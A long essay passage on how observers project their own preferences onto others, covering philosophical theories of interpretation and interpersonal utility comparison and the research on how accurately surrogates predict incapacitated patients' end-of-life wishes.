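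The architects' own preferences only partly explained what they imposed. Architects imposed the safe amount in 79.6% of cases where both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred the lottery. These figures should have been about the same if the architects were following their own preferences, the choosers' or any mixture of the two. Grossmann suggests that some options seem right for other people whatever one's own taste, perhaps because nobody can later regret having taken a sure €15. He found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and the lottery was barely better than the safe amount. Architects might have been less cautious on someone else's behalf if the lottery had been worth €25.

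Grossmann's model of the architect looks much like the formula for projection bias:

value of an option = φ × its value to the architect + (1 − φ) × its value to the chooser

He estimates φ (phi) at about one third, but α and φ measure different things. In the projection-bias model, α measures a mistake about the other person's utility, which someone who knew that utility would have no reason to make. φ is the weight an architect gives to what she wants for the chooser, so she can know exactly what he wants and still have a φ of one third. Someone who saw only which options she imposed could not tell whether she had misjudged what he wants or had known it and overruled him.

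### What helps?

When the distortion comes from a passing state, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's results directly support making the prediction while in the same state as the other person. A manager who wants to know whether her staff would stay an extra hour should think about it at the end of a long shift. She should write down her estimate and resist changing it once she is rested. She will still need other evidence, because individual predictors made large errors even when they were in the right state.

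Satisfying one's own need first may also help. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) found that people projected thirst more when the researchers had made them very thirsty and had not quenched their thirst. An observer who drinks a glass of water will probably stop exaggerating how thirsty everyone else is, but the projection-bias formula implies that he will then underestimate the thirst of somebody who really needs a drink.

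An observer who can't get into the other person's state can try to imagine it. *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior* (2018) reports that imagining being cold or hungry shifted people's own preferences for relevant activities. Imagining the state could plausibly help an observer predict what someone else wants, but a shift in his own preferences doesn't show that he judges the other person's more accurately. General instructions to take another person's perspective have not improved accuracy.

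More specific prompts have had mixed results. Healthy people estimated the quality of life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while patients reported 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson in which healthy people's estimates sometimes moved closer to patients' ratings after they thought carefully about how people adapt. Prompts meant to keep them from focusing on the illness made their estimates even lower and less accurate.

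An observer's confidence is a poor guide to whether any of this has worked. Among Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's predictors, those who had called themselves extremely confident at least once changed their first guess by 27% after they became tired, compared with 15% for the rest. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also cite research in which neither higher pay nor greater expertise much improved forecasts of how people respond to incentives. They recommend collecting forecasts from people who are in the relevant situation. Where possible, the observer can ask the person whose preference he wants to know.

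None of this would do much to correct the distortion caused by an observer's ideal. A patient architect won't become more tolerant of impatience by sharing the chooser's tiredness or thirst. Telling her what the chooser wants helps only partly, since she may still give weight to her own view. Giving the chooser better information had a larger effect in Grossmann's experiments, where architects intervened over 60% less often when the chooser was fully informed. When architects could decide what the chooser would learn about the lottery, about 80% chose to tell him something.

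## Can anyone interpret another person without assuming some likeness?

An observer who has put aside his own thirst and ideals still has to use his own mind to understand Mara. Several philosophers and economists have argued that this forces him to assume she is like him in some way. If they are right, some projection will remain however much he learns about her. They disagree about how she must be like him, because some are explaining how we understand words, others how we predict decisions, and others how we compare the strength of two people's wants.

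### Assuming that a stranger is mostly right

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and has no dictionary or bilingual friend to help. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) the speaker is Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The interpreter would like to conclude that it means "It is raining". But it could mean "It is snowing", if Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's argument goes roughly as follows:

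1. The interpreter can observe which sentences Kurt accepts, and when.
2. Whether Kurt accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what he believes. Any meaning will fit if the interpreter is willing to attribute strange enough beliefs to him.
3. The interpreter can't find out Kurt's beliefs in detail first, because he would need to understand Kurt's words to do so.
4. He therefore has to assume that most of Kurt's beliefs are true, going by his own view of what is true, and work out the meanings from there.

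Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson's version has two parts, according to notes by Lander University. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought (coherence) and assumes the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as we would (correspondence). This problem resembles the one about Mara's walk. Her behaviour depends on both her reward function and her planner, so the observer has to assume something about one to learn about the other.

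Charity is also useful between people who share a language. In another of Davidson's examples, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls differ in the position of a mast. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and hasn't misjudged where the mast is.

Davidson argued that interpretation requires charity, because nobody can have a false belief without also having many true ones. For Mara to be wrong about whether the near café opens on Mondays, she has to be right about many other things, such as what a café is. If she were wrong about all of those too, there would be no reason to say that her belief was about a café.

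McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if interpreting people required most of their beliefs to be true, traditional doubts about whether the external world or other minds exist could never arise. They do arise, so McGinn concludes that interpretation doesn't require charity. Davidson accepted that his view ruled out such wholesale doubt and counted this in its favour, so the objection will mainly persuade people who already take the doubt seriously.

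*The limit of charity and agreement* makes the more practical objection that few acts of interpretation start from scratch, so charity cannot be the basis of them all. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* sets out a possible answer, which is that Davidson was reconstructing how we could know what people mean, and it doesn't matter if we usually understand them in some other way. But then his argument shows at most that someone watching Mara would need the assumption to justify their interpretation from scratch, not that they actually make it.

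### Assuming that a stranger is understandable

Richard Grandy argued in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973) that interpreters should not aim to make people right. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher in the garden, whom Paul hasn't seen. An interpreter who wanted Paul's remark to be true would take it to be about the man in the garden, but Paul obviously means the man in front of him and is wrong.

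Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should suppose that Paul's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's own are. Anyone who saw that glass would think it held a martini, so Paul's mistake is easy to understand, but we could not explain how he knew about a stranger in the garden. Similarly, in the Sally and Anne test, an interpreter using the crudest form of charity would credit Sally with knowing that the marble is in the box. One following the principle of humanity would attribute to her the false belief that we would have had if we had left the room when she did.

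Davidson's defenders reply that his principle already allowed for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, and that Grandy's criticism applies to an earlier version by Willard Van Orman Quine. If so, the two principles are similar, but they can still lead to different conclusions about wants, especially if charity includes the assumption that people are rational. *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation* attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that we have to treat people as perfectly rational, or nearly so, to predict or explain what they do. An observer who took this literally would conclude that someone who smokes every day must want to smoke. An observer who followed Grandy, and had himself eaten cake he had resolved to refuse, could suppose that the smoker wants to quit but keeps giving in.

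A drawback of the principle of humanity is that it makes an observer's understanding of others depend on what he is like himself. An observer who has never been tempted may find the smoker baffling, and one who regrets all his own pleasures may see regret in a smoker who feels none.

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which has the same title as Davidson's paper, gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis thought the interpreter would still need some principles. One, a version of charity close to the principle of humanity, is that Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, with his evidence and upbringing. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for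 what he does.

The requirement of good reasons rules out the interpretation that Mara values the near café but always does what brings her the least reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depends on counting that interpretation as possible. Lewis could answer that it isn't, because his principles are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", and a state that reliably led Mara away from the near café wouldn't be a desire to go there. That seems right about the word "desire", but it doesn't remove the assumption, because anyone who describes Mara as wanting something makes it by using the word.

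Lewis also didn't prove that his principles leave only one interpretation of Karl. He wrote that if someone showed that the principles allowed two perfect solutions, this would prove only that we hadn't yet found them all. A reader who isn't already confident that there is one right answer has little reason to accept this.

### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theorists think people rely on likeness more directly. Suppose Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time. Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people who would be more upset, 96% said Mr Tees. Alvin Goldman, one of the main defenders of simulation theory, thinks these people imagined being in each man's position and noticed how they reacted. He doubts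 that they were applying a psychological law about missed flights.

Goldman explains predictions of decisions in the same way. The observer pretends to have the beliefs and desires he thinks Mara has, uses his own decision process to reach a decision without acting on it, and predicts that she will decide the same. This works only if her decision process resembles his and he keeps his own beliefs and desires out of the pretence.

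People often let their own states affect their judgments of others, and Goldman cites these egocentric errors as evidence for his theory. Readers who had just exercised were more likely to think that thirst would trouble stranded hikers most. It is hard to see why their own thirst would have changed their answer if they had been applying a theory about hikers. Goldman also cites patients whose brain damage has left them much less able to feel fear or disgust, and who are unusually bad at recognising the same emotion in other people's faces.

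Theory-theorists can explain egocentric errors too. A person with a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action still needs to know what Mara believes and wants, and may fill gaps in that knowledge with his own beliefs and desires. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, cites Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich as defenders of a mixed account in which theory plays the larger part. Such an account fits well with the finding that people stopped projecting cold and thirst onto others who they thought held opposing political views. This suggests that people's beliefs about who is similar to them determine when they use themselves as a model.

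Stich and Nichols also argue that if people predicted others' behaviour by simulation, they would be right more often than they are. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 and later said how much they would sell them for. Those who had picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been handed one. People who hear about the experiment generally don't expect such a gap, but they should if they are running the same decision process as the office workers. Simulation theorists answer that reading about a ticket is different from holding one, so the process received the wrong inputs. This may well be true, but if they can explain every wrong prediction this way, wrong predictions can't count against their theory.

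None of this shows that simulation is necessary. Goldman claims only that humans happen to work this way, and he allows theory a supporting role. Otterski describes other philosophers who think that we mostly understand people through their character, social roles and familiar patterns of behaviour, or that we can directly perceive some emotions and intentions. An observer who knows that Mara is a coffee critic may not need simulation to understand why she walks past the nearest café.

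Robert Gordon, another simulation theorist, rejects the idea that the observer first works out what he would do and then infers that Mara would do the same. A chess player who imagines the game from his opponent's side of the board treats the opponent's pieces as his own and the opponent's victory as the goal. In Gordon's view, the player hasn't transferred his own psychology to the opponent, because within the pretence "I" refers to the opponent. This is close to Adam Smith's second kind of imagining, in which the observer changes characters as well as circumstances. According to Otterski, Gordon's version is an exception to the usual rule that a simulator needs concepts such as belief and desire.

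The chess player knows what his opponent is trying to do because the rules of chess define winning. An observer of Mara has no such rules and must base each adjustment on what he knows about her. Gordon accepts that people make no adjustment where they have no reason to, so an observer who knows nothing about Mara will in practice attribute his own tastes to her. On Gordon's account, he should replace them when he can, but Gordon doesn't explain where he would find the replacements.

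### Comparing the strength of two people's wants

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) opens with the example of someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and may want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To do this, he has to compare his friends as well as understand each of them. But an economist's utility numbers have no common unit across people. If all of Ana's numbers were multiplied by ten, they would describe the same preferences, so saying that Ana would gain 3 from the ticket and Ben 2 means nothing until something connects their scales.

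John Harsanyi thought that people connect them by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* calls this process "imaginative empathy". His argument starts from the premise that people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and life experience. The same psychological laws, he adds, connect these causes with the resulting tastes in everybody. He writes

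utility of person i in position A = V(A, Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that explain i's tastes, and V is the same function for everyone. If the observer had Ana's biology and history, he would have her preferences too, so he can estimate what the concert is worth to her by estimating V.

Harsanyi called the assumption behind this the similarity postulate. Under it, we should expect people to react in much the same way once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. According to Gandjour, he defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. He also admitted that we know very little about V and will make significant errors, especially with people from very different backgrounds. If a group claimed to love an esoteric form of abstract art that left him cold despite his best efforts, he thought there might be no way to tell whether they really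 enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, accepts for the sake of argument that a universal formula links causes to preferences, and shows that it would still not compare people. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort and excitement depend on her age, t, and that her utility is

(t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement)

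With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, the formula gives 3.81 at age 30 and 3.93 at 60, so the older person seems better off. Dividing the formula by t/100 doesn't change her preferences at any given age, because it divides every option's utility by the same number. But the results become 12.7 at 30 and 6.6 at 60, so the younger person seems better off. We can't determine which formula to use from the preferences or their causes.

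The objection doesn't affect prediction, since both formulas give the right choice for a person of each age. An observer who knew Harsanyi's V and Mara's characteristics could predict which café she prefers, but couldn't tell from them whether she cares about coffee more than Ben cares about Mozart.

Harsanyi might have avoided the problem if everyone had the same extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives, including the tastes of the person living them. Everyone would then agree on whether it is better to be Ana or Ben at the concert. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome replies that people don't agree, and that knowing the causes of their disagreement doesn't remove it. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects an adviser would say the opposite. He knows his career has shaped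 his values, but they are still the values he judges with. He concludes that comparisons of well-being must come from something other than preferences.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that extended preferences make sense. Someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that he is neither, just as a sick person can prefer to be well. But they also argue that a theory that equates well-being with getting what one prefers cannot use these preferences to compare people's well-being without a serious drawback.

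Suppose rational and informed people keep their own values. An academic called Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated and would still rather be an academic. Her extended preferences then conflict with what the person who has those tastes prefers for himself. Under a theory that counts her preferences, one life may be better for him even though he prefers another.

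The theory could instead require that rational people never prefer the worse of two lives. But if they can still disagree, every disagreement makes the two lives incomparable. If even one rational person regarded education as bad, we couldn't say that more of it makes a life better. Finally, the theory could require that all rational people agree. Then what Robert would prefer under ideal conditions can depend on whether Sarah exists, because he doesn't count as rational unless he agrees with her. Greaves and Lederman also find this circular, since the theory would define rational preferences by what is better, and what is better by what rational people prefer.

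Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attacks the same theory of well-being without relying on extended preferences. Hausman argues that if we have only each person's ranking, we can compare people only by whether they are at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. With utility numbers we can go further, but only by giving everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. He considers that rule unfair and concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. The rule might be unfair to someone with large ambitions. Suppose Ana dreams of conducting every great orchestra and Ben's ambitions are modest. Attending one concert may then raise Ana's score by 0.001 and Ben's by 0.01, so Ben gets the ticket because his ambitions are smaller.

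In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes the claim that the 0-to-1 rule is the only one available, and adds that other plausible conceptions of well-being would also fail if they had to permit ethically acceptable comparisons.

Gandjour describes Davidson's later view that anyone who interprets another person already projects some of his own mental states onto that person, and so has a basis for comparing the two. Weintraub objected that this gives everyone's utilities the same range without showing how intense anyone's preferences are. In 2011 Mauro Rossi tried to repair the argument with a principle of similarity, which holds that we can interpret people only if we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour replies that people are usually in different circumstances, and that the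 principle then yields only ratios between the strengths of each person's own preferences. We might learn that Ana wants to see a concert twice as much as a film, and that Ben wants to see the concert three times as much as the film, but not which of them wants to see the concert more.

### Do people share an empathy module?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem seems to conflict with ordinary life, where people work out what others want by watching them, and the people being watched often confirm the conclusions. Armstrong suggests that this happens because evolution has given everyone roughly the same way of interpreting behaviour. Each person has something like an empathy module, which estimates what someone wants from how they behave, and a prediction module, which uses that estimate to forecast what they will do. Two people who watch Mara will therefore reach similar conclusions, and so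 will Mara when she applies her own empathy module to her private deliberations.

If this is right, observers agree because they share assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, so their agreement doesn't refute the theorem. Their successful predictions don't refute it either, because the theorem allows very different accounts of Mara's wants to predict her behaviour equally well. Armstrong thinks empathy works well in typical situations, but less well across cultures or for minds very unlike ours.

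Armstrong also sees a lesson for programmers. Someone who builds a clickbait detector, for instance, has to collect articles that people click on but don't really want to read, and uses their own empathy to decide which articles those are. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such a program to do badly in unfamiliar situations, where the programmer's judgments no longer guide it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that people simulate one another but doubts that anyone needs a special module to understand what a want is. He compares it to a new factory worker learning what a colleague means by saying that a machine is "flooping". After enough examples, the worker notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt. The concept is fuzzy but usable. Byrnes thinks that aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, from labelled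 examples and many videos of people, even if their own motives were nothing like ours. He adds that a prison guard who feels no empathy for a prisoner can still see that the prisoner is trying to escape.

Armstrong answers that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas wants are interpretations we put on people. Byrnes replies that his proposal is compatible with the theorem, because he isn't trying to split human behaviour into a reward function and a planner. He only wants the aliens to sort things into the categories we use.

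Byrnes argues persuasively that his aliens don't have to resemble Mara in their tastes or emotions, and only have to notice roughly the same patterns in the world as we do. But they also need a human to label the examples. When the examples don't cover a case, such as whether someone who keeps clicking on outrageous posts wants to see them, the aliens can rely only on whatever similarities they happen to notice. So Byrnes shows that an observer can do without an empathy module of its own if it can use the results of someone else's.

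### From some likeness to shared tastes

An observer who can't stand coffee can easily understand Mara's walk to the far café, though he couldn't if he had to assume that she shared his tastes. He only has to assume that she knows where the café is and is going there for something she wants. Each argument requires a likeness of this general kind.

| Argument | What the observer has to assume | What can still differ |
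|---|---|---|
| Davidson's charity | Mara's beliefs are mostly true and consistent | Many of her beliefs, and nearly all her tastes |
| Grandy's humanity | Her beliefs and wants hang together as his do | What she has seen, and what she enjoys |
| Lewis's charity | She wants what he would want with her history | Anything that her history explains |
| Goldman's simulation | Her decision process resembles his | The beliefs and wants that go into it |
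| Gordon's simulation | She is like him where he has no reason to adjust | Everything he knows to be different |
| Harsanyi's postulate | The same causes would give them the same tastes | The causes, and so the tastes |
| Rossi's principle | They would have the same preferences in the same circumstances | The circumstances |
| Armstrong's modules | Observers share a way of reading wants | The wants they read |
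| Byrnes's examples | The learner can notice the patterns behind human labels | The learner's own motives |

Lewis, Harsanyi and Rossi come closest to saying that Mara wants what the observer wants, because all three ask what he would want in her place. How much he learns by assuming that she wants the same thing depends on what counts as her place. If it includes only the street, the prices and the weather, the assumption is false, since two people in the same queue order different drinks. If it also includes her genes, her palate and everything that has happened to her, the assumption is probably true but nearly useless, because it means only that someone exactly like Mara would want what Mara wants. Between these extremes, he can test the assumption, for example by finding out whether people who grew up in the same city tend to like the same coffee.

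An observer may need to share *some* of the other person's wants, or at least see the point of them. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask him what for, and if he insisted that he wanted it for nothing and saw nothing good about it, we would doubt that we had understood him. But if he said he likes the smell, we would understand why he wants the mud without wanting any ourselves.

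When the observer guesses at Mara's tastes, the weight he should give his own dislike of coffee depends on how closely their tastes are correlated and on what else he knows. None of these arguments determines that weight, and he could accept every assumption in the table even if the correlation were zero.

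## What should be done when the person cannot be asked?

Mara can send back a milky coffee if an observer wrongly guesses that she would like one, but a patient in a coma can't correct the relative who tells the doctors what she would want. Usually nobody finds out whether the relative was right. Some people write an advance directive, which records the treatments they would accept or refuse, but many never do, and no directive covers everything that might happen. Someone else then has to decide without the best evidence, and researchers have spent decades testing how well people do this.

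### Two standards for deciding

Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision that the patient would have made. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known version in which the surrogate imagines that the patient miraculously woke up for a few moments, and considers what she would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what she would have chosen from the moral claim that following that choice is right. Tests of accuracy can help only with the factual question.

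Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose whatever would be best for the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) explain in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* that surrogates are traditionally supposed to use this standard when they know little about what the patient wanted. They also explain that UK law combines the patient's wishes and best interests.

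Deciding what is in a patient's best interests usually still requires guessing at their preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that in many of these cases no treatment is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks against the benefits. If an operation offers a one in five chance of recovery and a four in five chance of lifelong paralysis, a doctor can't tell from the medical facts alone whether it is good for the patient.

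### How often are surrogates right?

Surrogates predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time, according to a review that David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published in 2006. It covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Nobody can ask incapacitated patients what they want, so the studies used hypothetical scenarios. In one, the patient imagined that a stroke had left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that she would probably never wake up. She said whether she would want the doctors to revive her if her heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicted her answer.

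Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler later added, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), that surrogates patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate. Real surrogates may also be right less than 68% of the time, because they are frightened and grieving when they decide.

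Tossing a coin would give 50% on a yes-or-no question, so 68% seems to show that surrogates know something about the patient. But a surrogate can also do well by knowing what nearly everybody wants. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put four scenarios about a stroke to 200 patients in an emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, and to the person each patient would have wanted as a surrogate. The pairs agreed 76.5% of the time. To see how much of this agreement could be luck, Bryant and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa:

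kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is how often the surrogates' answers would match the patients' if the same number of yeses and noes were assigned to patients at random. Kappa is 1 if every pair agrees and 0 if pairs agree only as often as expected by chance.

In one scenario, the choice was between no treatment and tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Patients and their surrogates agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of each group chose the drug, so patients and surrogates paired at random would agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

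The last column of the table is calculated from the same data. It shows how often someone would have been right by predicting the more popular answer for every patient.

| The choice | Agreement | Kappa | Right if one always predicts the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
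| tPA or a trial that shifts patients towards the treatment that is doing better | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa can be very low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if the pairs almost always agree. They think another statistic, AC1, is fairer, and it is 0.96 for the choice between tPA and no treatment. They are right if the question is how often patients would get the treatment they want, and 96% is excellent. But the high agreement doesn't show whether surrogates know anything particular about the patient. Only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates of four of them got it wrong.

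Someone who had never met the patients but guessed the most common answer for each scenario would have been right more often than the surrogates in all four. That requires knowing the most common answer in advance, which is easy for tPA but hard for an unusual trial. The surrogates also heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients, so some may have said what they would choose themselves instead of predicting the patient's choice.

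### Whose wishes do surrogates predict?

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, asked surrogates what they would want for themselves as well as what the patient would want. One of their studies involved 60 college students and a parent of each, and the other involved 361 elderly outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the person whose wishes they were predicting, and most of their errors came from projection.

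Fagerlin and colleagues also found that surrogates who projected were right more often than surrogates who predicted the opposite of their own choice. Projection can cause most of the errors and still be more accurate if most predictions are projections. Suppose 80 out of 100 surrogates predict that the patient wants what they want, and 62 of them are right. The other 20 predict the opposite, and 12 are right. Projection then causes 18 of the 26 errors, but it is right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the alternative.

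So these findings don't show that projection made the surrogates less accurate, because we don't know what they would have predicted without it. In the example, the 20 who departed from their own preferences did well to do so, since only 8 would have been right by projecting. Presumably they knew something about the patient. The other 80 might have done worse if someone had told them to stop projecting and given them no other information.

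Surrogates seem to overestimate how similar they are to the patient. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) asked 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Riyadh to rank 47 statements about the end of life by priority. Each person ranked them once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would. People's predictions correlated at 0.68 with their own rankings, but only 0.42 with their relative's. When Hammami and colleagues removed the influence of the predictor's own ranking, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26.

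These averages imply that relatives' actual rankings correlated at roughly 0.35. Someone who submitted his own ranking as the prediction would therefore have scored about 0.35. People's actual predictions scored 0.42, so their knowledge of each other helped only a little. They were still quite confident, with an average rating of 3.35 out of 4.

Spouses were the most confident, but siblings were more accurate on some of the measures. For example, siblings correctly predicted which treatment outcomes their relative would find acceptable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children. This raises a problem for laws that rank relatives by how close they are to the patient, though with 30 pairs of each kind, the order could easily change in another sample. The participants were also mostly healthy, with an average age of 35.

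### Deciding is different from predicting

A surrogate can know what the patient wants and still choose something else. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would decide. The participants expected their partner to decide much as they had for themselves. But when a life-saving treatment might reduce quality of life, they were more willing to accept it for their partner than for themselves.

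In 2020, Batteux and colleagues looked for the reasons by recruiting 12 couples, who had been together for 41 years on average. They described three situations in which the patient would die without treatment. The chance that the treatment would restore the patient's health varied from 90% down to 10%. If it failed, the patient would die, be confined to bed or lose awareness, depending on the situation. Participants said which chances they would accept for themselves and for their partner. On average, the lowest chance they would accept was about 9 percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves.

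Almost everyone said they were trying to do what their partner would want. But they also didn't want to lose their partner, or to be the one who said no. One woman said of her husband, "I'm willing to risk that lower percentage, but I don't think he would." She knew their preferences differed, so she wasn't projecting. She put her own first, as some of the people in the experiments on paternalism did.

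The couples' real mistakes seem to have been about risk. Most participants said they would rather die than live with a very poor quality of life, and knew that their partner felt the same. They were much less sure what chance of recovery their partner would accept. One person would take a 10% chance, while others wanted 50% or even 80%. A surrogate who knows that "she wouldn't want to live like that" may still not know whether she would accept a one in three chance of recovery. The study had only 12 couples, and Batteux and colleagues left one out of the figures because of its unusual preferences, so this explanation is little more than a good hypothesis.

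### Does it help to have talked about it?

People can be wrong about their partner's end-of-life wishes even when they think they know them. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what people over 50 in Switzerland believed about their partner's wishes with what the partner said. More than 80% of the 667 respondents thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were exactly right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Only 7.5% were wrong about whether avoiding pain was important to their partner, while 42% were wrong about the importance their partner placed on choosing where to die.

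Respondents who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well got about 0.7 more answers exactly right, out of 11, than those who said they knew little. But here too, guessing the most common answer would have been hard to improve on. For example, 94.6% of people would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. Only 81.3% correctly stated their partner's wish on this question, partly because about a tenth said they had no idea.

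Meier and colleagues didn't test whether earlier conversations had helped, and studies that tested this have had conflicting results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists several of them. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Daniel Sulmasy and others, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and a 1998 study of 300 pairs found a smaller benefit. A 2008 study of 2,750 couples by Sara Moorman and a colleague found that discussion made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) reports that spouses projected their own preferences whether or not they had talked.

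People who discuss death with their partner probably differ from those who don't, so randomised trials are better evidence. Howard and colleagues cite two as evidence that prior conversations don't improve surrogates' predictions. The experiment in which asking a partner helped so much seems to contradict this, but its participants had asked about the very statements they were about to predict, and asking about half of the statements didn't help them predict the rest. Most couples who have discussed death have probably covered much less than half of what a doctor might ask.

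If this is the reason, couples should discuss particular situations and odds, and make sure they have the same situation in mind. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. Some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, and others only heard a description. Everyone who saw the video predicted their own patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of the others. There were only 14 pairs, so the result needs repeating.

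Patients' preferences can also change after they have discussed them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in ways nobody could have predicted, so even a surrogate who remembered every word would sometimes be wrong. But discussion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because the people in Batteux and colleagues' interviews who had had such discussions found the decision easier to face.

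### How bad would it be to live like that?

A healthy surrogate also has to imagine a life that neither she nor the patient has led. Healthy people tend to rate such a life lower than patients do, as with dialysis (0.39 against 0.56). Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson discussed such gaps in a 2003 commentary, *Whose quality of life?* Healthy people may think about the hours attached to a machine and forget the rest of the week, which goes on much as before. They may also underestimate how far people adapt, or picture a worse case of the illness than most patients have. But some of the gap could come from how patients use the scale.

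Clayton and colleagues list a 2017 study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs by Gina Bravo and others. Surrogates in the study predicted less accurately when they and the patient rated the quality of life in the imagined condition differently.

They also matter for health budgets, where economists often multiply years of life by a rating of their quality. Suppose a transplant would give someone on dialysis ten years of perfect health instead of ten years of dialysis. The transplant is worth 6.1 years of perfect health by the healthy people's rating, or 10 × (1 − 0.39), and 4.4 by the patients' rating, or 10 × (1 − 0.56). But if the choice is between ten more years on dialysis and death, those years are worth 3.9 by the healthy people's rating and 5.6 by the patients'. Using the patients' ratings therefore strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for curing them.

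People who favour the public's ratings argue that the public pays for the care and that anyone might fall ill. They also worry that patients who have learned to expect little will seem to need little. The argument for patients' ratings is that patients know what the condition is like, and it seems perverse to value a life on dialysis according to other people's mistaken fear of it. Patients' ratings seem the better evidence of what living with the condition is like, but we can't tell from them alone how much a cure is worth, because someone can be happy on dialysis and still badly want a transplant.

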